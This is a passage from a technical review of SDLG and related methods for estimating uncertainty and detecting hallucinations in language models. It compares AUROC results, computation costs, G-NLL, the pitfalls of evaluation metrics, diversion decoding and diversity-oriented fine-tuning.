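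SDLG gets its highest AUROC values on TruthfulQA. This is also surprising because a model that has thoroughly learned a misconception should repeat it with low semantic entropy, so one would expect these errors to be the hardest to detect.

The scoring rule may be part of the explanation. The preprint marks "I have no comment" as correct for the question about Ted Cruz's secret identity. This reply shares few words with any plausible false answer, so it easily passes the threshold, while a correct sentence that differs from a misconception by a word or two may fail. If non-committal replies make up much of the "correct" group, a high AUROC partly reflects how easily a method can tell them from ordinary sentences. The Ted Cruz case was probably easy for SDLG, because the five SDLG alternatives that the preprint lists all had much lower length-normalised probabilities than the initial answer.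 This explanation is only a conjecture, because the preprint doesn't break down the correct answers by type and also marks the full sentence about the wardrobe as correct.

Under the other scoring measures, the size of SDLG's lead also depends on how a correct answer is defined. With BLEURT at a threshold of 0.5, its advantage over corrected multinomial sampling on TruthfulQA almost disappears. SDLG is slightly behind with the smallest model (0.772 against 0.781) and practically level with the largest (0.828 against 0.827). At a threshold of 1.0, it is clearly ahead, with 0.894 against 0.824 for the smallest model.

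On TriviaQA, SDLG's lead also grows under a stricter standard, to between 0.015 and 0.021 when only an exact match under Rouge-L counts as correct. On CoQA, however, diverse beam search beats SDLG by 0.685 to 0.672 with the smallest model at the strictest BLEURT threshold. Aichberger and colleagues write that the improvements persist across thresholds and sample sizes, which fairly describes the general trend but not every setting.

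The preprint also contains two sets of TruthfulQA figures that differ slightly. For corrected multinomial sampling under the same measure and threshold, the main table gives 0.846, 0.896 and 0.864 for the 2.7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter models, while the fuller table in the appendix gives 0.860, 0.903 and 0.868. SDLG's values are the same in both, so the appendix figures reduce its lead for these models to between 0.05 and 0.06. The largest mismatch is in SAR's score with the 30-billion-parameter model, which is 0.517 in one table and 0.637 in the other. None of these differences changes which method comes first, but the exact margins are uncertain.

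### More meanings from less computation

SDLG found more distinct meanings than multinomial sampling. On CoQA, it produced 19% more semantic clusters by the second output and 74% more by the tenth, counting the initial answer as the first. The comparison used the temperature at which multinomial sampling detected errors best, so a higher temperature might have narrowed the gap but made error detection somewhat worse.

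But CoQA is the dataset where SDLG and multinomial sampling tie, so finding 74% more meanings did not noticeably improve the ranking of answers. Perhaps most of the extra meanings had too little probability to change the entropy much, or they turned up about as often for correct answers as for wrong ones. In either case, the number of clusters measures how well the search works, not how well the method detects errors.

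The case for SDLG's efficiency is stronger. SDLG reuses the initial answer up to the token it changes, so it saves the most computation when that token comes late. If it changes the eighth token of a twelve-token answer, the model generates only about four more tokens, whereas multinomial sampling generates all twelve. Changing the first word saves almost nothing, so the benefit depends on where the important words are.

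Aichberger and colleagues report that SDLG needed on average at least 15% fewer arithmetic operations than multinomial sampling on TruthfulQA, 33% fewer on CoQA and 21% fewer on TriviaQA. With the smallest model, this advantage grew with the number of samples and the length of the questions and answers. SAR requires more computation than multinomial sampling because it produces the same generations and then also checks them token by token.

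SDLG requires a forward and a backward pass through the NLI model. Aichberger and colleagues call this computation minor compared with generating a single token, which seems optimistic for the smaller language models. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token in a forward pass, and four more in a backward pass. An NLI model with 300 million parameters that reads a twelve-token answer twice would then need about 43 billion operations. This is less than the 30-billion-parameter language model needs to generate one token, but about as much as the smallest model needs to generate eight. Nine complete answers of that length come to 108 tokens, so the added computation is modest in either case.

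The preprint makes the bolder claim that one SDLG alternative "usually" does better than up to ten outputs from other methods. If this holds widely, it matters more than the savings per answer, because a user could generate one extra answer instead of nine. But this is hard to reconcile with the CoQA results for corrected multinomial sampling. Ten SDLG outputs only tie with ten ordinary ones there, so a single alternative could beat those ten only if SDLG got worse as it added more. The claim is easier to believe for TruthfulQA, where SDLG has a clear lead, or when SDLG is compared with the original estimator.

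The experiments took under 1,000 GPU hours in total on Nvidia A100s. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) published the code, including scripts to run the experiments and analyse the results, so other groups can repeat them with newer models.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

The answers in all three datasets are at most a sentence long. Aichberger and colleagues leave summarisation to future work and note that judging whether a long text is correct is itself difficult. Longer texts would also be harder to cluster, since two summaries can agree on most facts and differ on one. The researchers suggest replacing the strict clusters with a continuous measure of similarity, which they expect would require only small changes to SDLG.

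They also leave estimating epistemic uncertainty to future work, along with a search that takes account of all earlier answers, which they expect to give better results.

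## Later tests, competing methods and doubts about the evaluation

Park and Cho built a diversity-steered sampler that takes all earlier answers into account, and compared it with their own reimplementation of SDLG. The sampler adjusts the model's token probabilities during generation, so it doesn't need an initial answer to edit.

### Steering each answer away from the earlier ones

Suppose the model has already produced a set $S$ of answers and is partway through the next one. For each candidate token $y_t$, an NLI model compares the text so far, including that token, with every answer in $S$. The sampler then lowers the token's log-probability according to the closest match:

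$$\log \tilde{q}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

Here $E$ is the average of the entailment probabilities in the two directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first would make the text resemble an earlier answer ($E = 0.9$) and the second would not ($E = 0.1$). With $\lambda = 1$, the rescaled probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60, so the second token is now more likely to be sampled. The importance weights then correct for this change, with a factor of about 1.5 for the first token and 0.67 for the second.

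Ordinary NLI models are designed for complete sentences, so Park and Cho trained DeBERTa further on sentences cut off at every possible point, updating only about 0.3% of its parameters. Its accuracy stayed at 91% on complete pairs and reached 73% on a set of mostly truncated pairs. The penalty starts at zero for each answer and grows when the similarity exceeds 0.3, close to the one-third that the NLI model typically outputs for a single token.

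The weights seem to work reasonably well. The effective sample size, an estimate of how many ordinary draws would be equally informative, stayed above 40% of the number of samples drawn. The estimator also includes a control variate, a correction term meant to reduce variance. As printed in the main text, this term is a weighted average of deviations from a mean computed with the same weights, so it is always zero and has no effect.

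Steering can also produce nonsense. When Park and Cho asked Llama 3 for one way to measure the Hubble constant, eight ordinary samples covered two methods, Cepheid stars and supernovae. Eight steered samples fell into seven clusters. One was a valid new method based on the cosmic microwave background, but four were nonsensical, including "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha". These answers had low probability, so the weights should discount them, but they still made up half the sample.

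The sampler is also slow. At every step, the NLI model has to compare many candidate tokens with all the earlier answers, although considering only the most probable tokens reduces the work. The sampler also has to generate its answers one after another, whereas SDLG can generate its alternatives in parallel.

### How SDLG performed in the comparison

The comparison used 16 outputs per question on the three datasets from the original SDLG experiments and on AmbigQA, whose questions often have several answers. The models were OPT with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion. An answer counted as correct if its Rouge-L similarity to the closest reference reached 0.3. The table gives the mean AUROC over five subsets of 200 questions, with the standard deviation across subsets.

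| Dataset | Model | Ordinary sampling | SDLG | Diversity-steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | OPT 6.7b | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.02 |
| | OPT 13b | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| | Llama 3 8b | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | OPT 6.7b | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |
| | OPT 13b | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |
| | Llama 3 8b | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
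| AmbigQA | OPT 13b | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.04 |
| | Llama 3 8b | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.05 | 0.76 ± 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA | OPT 6.7b | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |
| | OPT 13b | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| | Llama 3 8b | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.02 |

SDLG beats ordinary sampling in eight of the eleven settings, ties in one and loses in two, with an average lead of just under 0.06. It also beats diverse beam search in eight settings. The steered sampler beats SDLG in nine settings, and its average lead across all eleven is about 0.03. Many of the individual differences are no larger than the spreads, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single result.

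In the original experiments, SDLG had a large lead on TruthfulQA and a tiny one on TriviaQA. In this later test, it leads by 0.12 and 0.14 on TriviaQA with the OPT models but trails on TruthfulQA with two of the three models.

A weak baseline may explain the large TriviaQA gains. The SDLG paper tuned the temperature of multinomial sampling and got AUROCs of 0.822 and 0.838 with the same two OPT models. The ordinary sampling in this table used a temperature of 1 and got 0.66 and 0.72. The two papers used different questions and thresholds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Kuhn and colleagues also found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best on TriviaQA.

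Park and Cho also tried a temperature of 2, which raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.69 for the smaller OPT model on CoQA but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.55 for Llama 3 on AmbigQA. No single temperature suits every case, which supports the SDLG paper's argument that a method without a temperature setting is more convenient.

The scoring rule may explain the difference on TruthfulQA. The SDLG paper subtracted an answer's similarity to the closest false reference, while Park and Cho describe only taking the best match among the references. If SDLG's lead depends on that subtraction, it is weaker evidence that the method detects false statements well.

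The comparison is a limited test of SDLG. Park and Cho applied the same estimator to every method's outputs, so they tested SDLG's search without its original formula. Their simplified token matching may also have hurt SDLG's results, so a more faithful implementation might narrow the gap with the steered sampler.

### A score that needs only one answer

Three of SDLG's four developers soon questioned whether estimating uncertainty requires several answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) proposed G-NLL, which needs only one answer. The model generates it by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at each step, and G-NLL is the negative log-likelihood of that answer.

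Their argument starts from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic score is minus the log of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. If the outcomes come from the model itself, the expected penalty is the Shannon entropy, so semantic entropy also rests on this score. The zero-one score is simpler. The penalty is zero if the outcome is the one the forecast considered most likely, and one otherwise. For a model whose most likely answer is $y^*$, the expected penalty is

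$$1 - p(y^* \mid x, w)$$

The zero-one uncertainty replaces entropy as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty and depends only on the probability of the top answer. If that probability is 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 nats when one alternative has the remaining 0.4, and 1.23 nats when four alternatives have 0.1 each. The zero-one uncertainty is 0.4 in both cases. If the model's probabilities are reliable, the top answer is also wrong 40% of the time in both cases, so ignoring how the remaining probability is distributed may not make wrong answers much harder to detect.

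Taking the negative logarithm of $p(y^* \mid x, w)$ instead keeps the same ranking. Finding $y^*$ exactly would require a search through all possible answers, so G-NLL uses the greedy answer as an approximation:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, w)$$

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets a score of 0.38. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely answer if a slightly less likely first word leads to a much more likely ending. In simulations with a 20-token vocabulary and four-token answers, however, the greedy answer's probability was usually close to the maximum, while entropy estimates from several samples still varied widely. Aichberger and colleagues also derived bounds on how many samples are needed to estimate each quantity, and the bound for entropy grows with the square of the largest importance weight. These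 bounds only give a number of samples that is enough, so they suggest but don't prove that entropy is harder to estimate.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each before and after instruction tuning. The models answered trivia questions, elementary maths problems and real Google queries in a short phrase or a full sentence. G-NLL was compared with five entropy scores, each computed from ten samples at a tuned temperature. It had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 scenarios and averaged 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the next best score.

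The five losses include all three scenarios with the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, the closest of the six to the models people use, and both full-sentence tasks with Falcon Mamba. G-NLL's average lead shrinks from 0.014 to 0.009 when the initial answer comes from five-beam search, as in the SDLG experiments. These margins are small, but G-NLL requires generating only the answer itself.

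Length normalisation made G-NLL worse in all 18 scenarios. For full sentences from the smaller pretrained Llama model, it lowered the AUROC from 0.649 to 0.532. Averaging over the tokens dilutes the effect of the few improbable ones, which carry most of the information about uncertainty. The SDLG paper reports length-normalised probabilities for its sample answers, so SDLG may lose some information in the same way.

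Aichberger and colleagues concede that G-NLL doesn't account for meaning. In the earlier example, a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 gets a score of 0.69, the same as a model that gives Paris 0.5 and Rome 0.4. A score based on meaning would use the probability of the most likely semantic cluster, but estimating that probability would again require generating several answers. Short phrases generated by greedy decoding leave little room for paraphrase, which may be why G-NLL does best on them.

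The paper cites SDLG as a way to improve sampling but does not include it as a baseline, comparing G-NLL only with the established forms of entropy. The two methods can be compared indirectly on short TriviaQA answers judged by word overlap, where G-NLL's margin over the best sampling method ranged from −0.004 to 0.014, depending on the model. SDLG's lead over corrected multinomial sampling on TriviaQA was 0.005 to 0.009, with older models. G-NLL therefore plausibly matches SDLG on short factual answers with a fraction of the computation, but only a direct test could confirm this. There is even less evidence for full sentences, where SDLG's search should help most.

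### How the choice of metric changes the rankings

All of these comparisons depend on automatic labels for which answers are correct. SDLG's four developers examined this problem a year later in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which compared word-overlap measures such as Rouge with language models that decide whether an answer matches the reference (LLM judges). The two kinds of metric often gave conflicting results for individual answers. They also produced different rankings of the uncertainty methods on CoQA and SQuAD, another set of questions about passages.

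Random errors in the labels are the less serious problem. If a share $p$ of the labels is flipped at random, the expected AUROC becomes

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped at random, methods with true values of 0.90 and 0.80 would score 0.82 and 0.74, so the gap narrows but the order stays the same. Systematic errors can change the order. For instance, a word-overlap metric may mark correct answers as wrong because they are long. An uncertainty score that rises with length would then look better than it is, because it gives high values to those same answers.

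To measure how much this matters, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each uncertainty method ranked in the top three on question-answering tasks. They used the average of several LLM judges as the reference, then repeated the count using whichever correctness metric favoured each method most.

| Uncertainty method | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable metric |
|---|---|---|
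| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| G-NLL | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

A researcher could make even answer length look like one of the better methods by choosing the metric. The table also weakens the case for G-NLL, which reached the top three less often than length-normalised semantic entropy under the averaged judges. This seems to conflict with the paper's own statement that length normalisation hurts in practically all settings except one, where the researchers scrambled the input text.

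LLM judges' verdicts vary with the model, the prompt and the random seed. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC reached 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Using four judges roughly halved the deviation, and using more than ten added little benefit. The G-NLL experiments used one judge model, so each row of their results is less certain than the average over all rows.

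Ielanskyi and colleagues computed semantic entropy with the SDLG paper's implementation but did not test SDLG's search. Their findings are still relevant to the original results, which relied on Rouge and BLEURT. SDLG's small leads on TriviaQA are the least certain, since a modest systematic bias could produce or hide a difference of 0.01. The tie on CoQA is no more certain. The SDLG paper reported several metrics and thresholds, which makes selective reporting less of a concern, but all its metrics measure similarity to a reference and may share the same biases. The gain from correcting the estimator is more credible because it was much larger on TruthfulQA and has a mathematical justification.

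TruthfulQA, the dataset on which SDLG made its largest gains in the original experiments, is also in doubt. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested on it because reviewers asked them to, but left the results out of their statistics. TruthfulQA's questions set a misconception against the truth, and which of the two a model is more likely to give depends on details of its training. The researchers therefore found it unclear what kind of uncertainty a correct answer reflects.

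Tasks with exact checks avoid the labelling problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. Simple methods were often competitive on these tasks (G-NLL, for example, did well on code), but no method was best on all of them. Testing SDLG on such tasks would be informative but difficult, since its NLI model compares the meanings of sentences and there is no obvious way to use it to check whether two programs do the same thing.

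### Measuring resistance and training for variety

Another way to use fewer generations is to measure how hard it is to make the model change its answer. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) first obtains the greedy answer and then asks the model the same question again. Whenever the next word would make the new text too close to the greedy answer, the decoder rejects it and takes the next most probable word.

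Asked for the capital of France, the model kept steering back to Paris, at one point through a "drumroll" and the spelling "Par-ee". Asked which US state was the last to reintroduce alcohol after Prohibition, it switched from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections. The test resembles SDLG's stress test, in which a confident model recovers from "Albert Schweitzer" to name Einstein. Unlike SDLG, which uses only the finished answers, diversion decoding also measures how hard it is to divert the model during generation. It records six features, including the number of rejected tokens and their probabilities, and a trained classifier turns them into a hallucination score.

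Abdeen and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,300 labelled TriviaQA questions and tested it on 3,600 others with two Llama 2 models. Its AUROC was 0.747 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.785 for the 13-billion one, against 0.719 and 0.721 for semantic entropy. The median token use was 3.6 times that of the original answer, compared with ten times for ten samples. But the classifier learned from labelled answers in the same dataset as the test questions, while semantic entropy doesn't learn from labelled answers. The experiments don't show whether the classifier would work on other kinds of questions, and they didn't include SDLG.

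Both SDLG and diversion decoding leave the language model unchanged. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) retrain the model instead, because instruction-tuned models may give similar outputs even when they are uncertain. In a pilot study on SQuAD, Llama 3 gave identical outputs in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations, which makes semantic entropy zero in those cases.

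SDLG could catch some of these errors by finding alternatives that the ten runs missed. But if the model gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.99, SDLG's weights will correctly give any alternative almost no influence on the uncertainty score, which will stay low. Catching those errors requires changing the model's own probabilities.

Li and colleagues trained models either on several paraphrases of the correct answer to each question or to prefer a varied list of paraphrases to a repetitive one. Both methods teach a model to vary its wording while keeping the meaning the same, yet the first raised semantic entropy more for wrong answers than for correct ones. At a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct answers, the share of hallucinations that went undetected fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on the Google queries and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

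They tested three models on three datasets. Combining the two kinds of training raised the AUROC in all nine cases, with the largest gain for Qwen 2.5 on TriviaQA, from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers already reached 0.803 there, so much of that gain came from fine-tuning itself. The combined method beat ordinary fine-tuning in every case, but by only 0.006 to 0.040.

Llama 3's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69.3% to 61.0% after the combined training. A user would see more wrong answers, though a larger share of them would be flagged. Training only on the preference between varied and repetitive lists avoided this drop and still raised Llama 3's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.778 to 0.816. Li and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models also beat higher temperatures, diverse beam search and nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. They don't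 name SDLG as one of the methods compared, although it was designed for the same problem of samples that vary too little.
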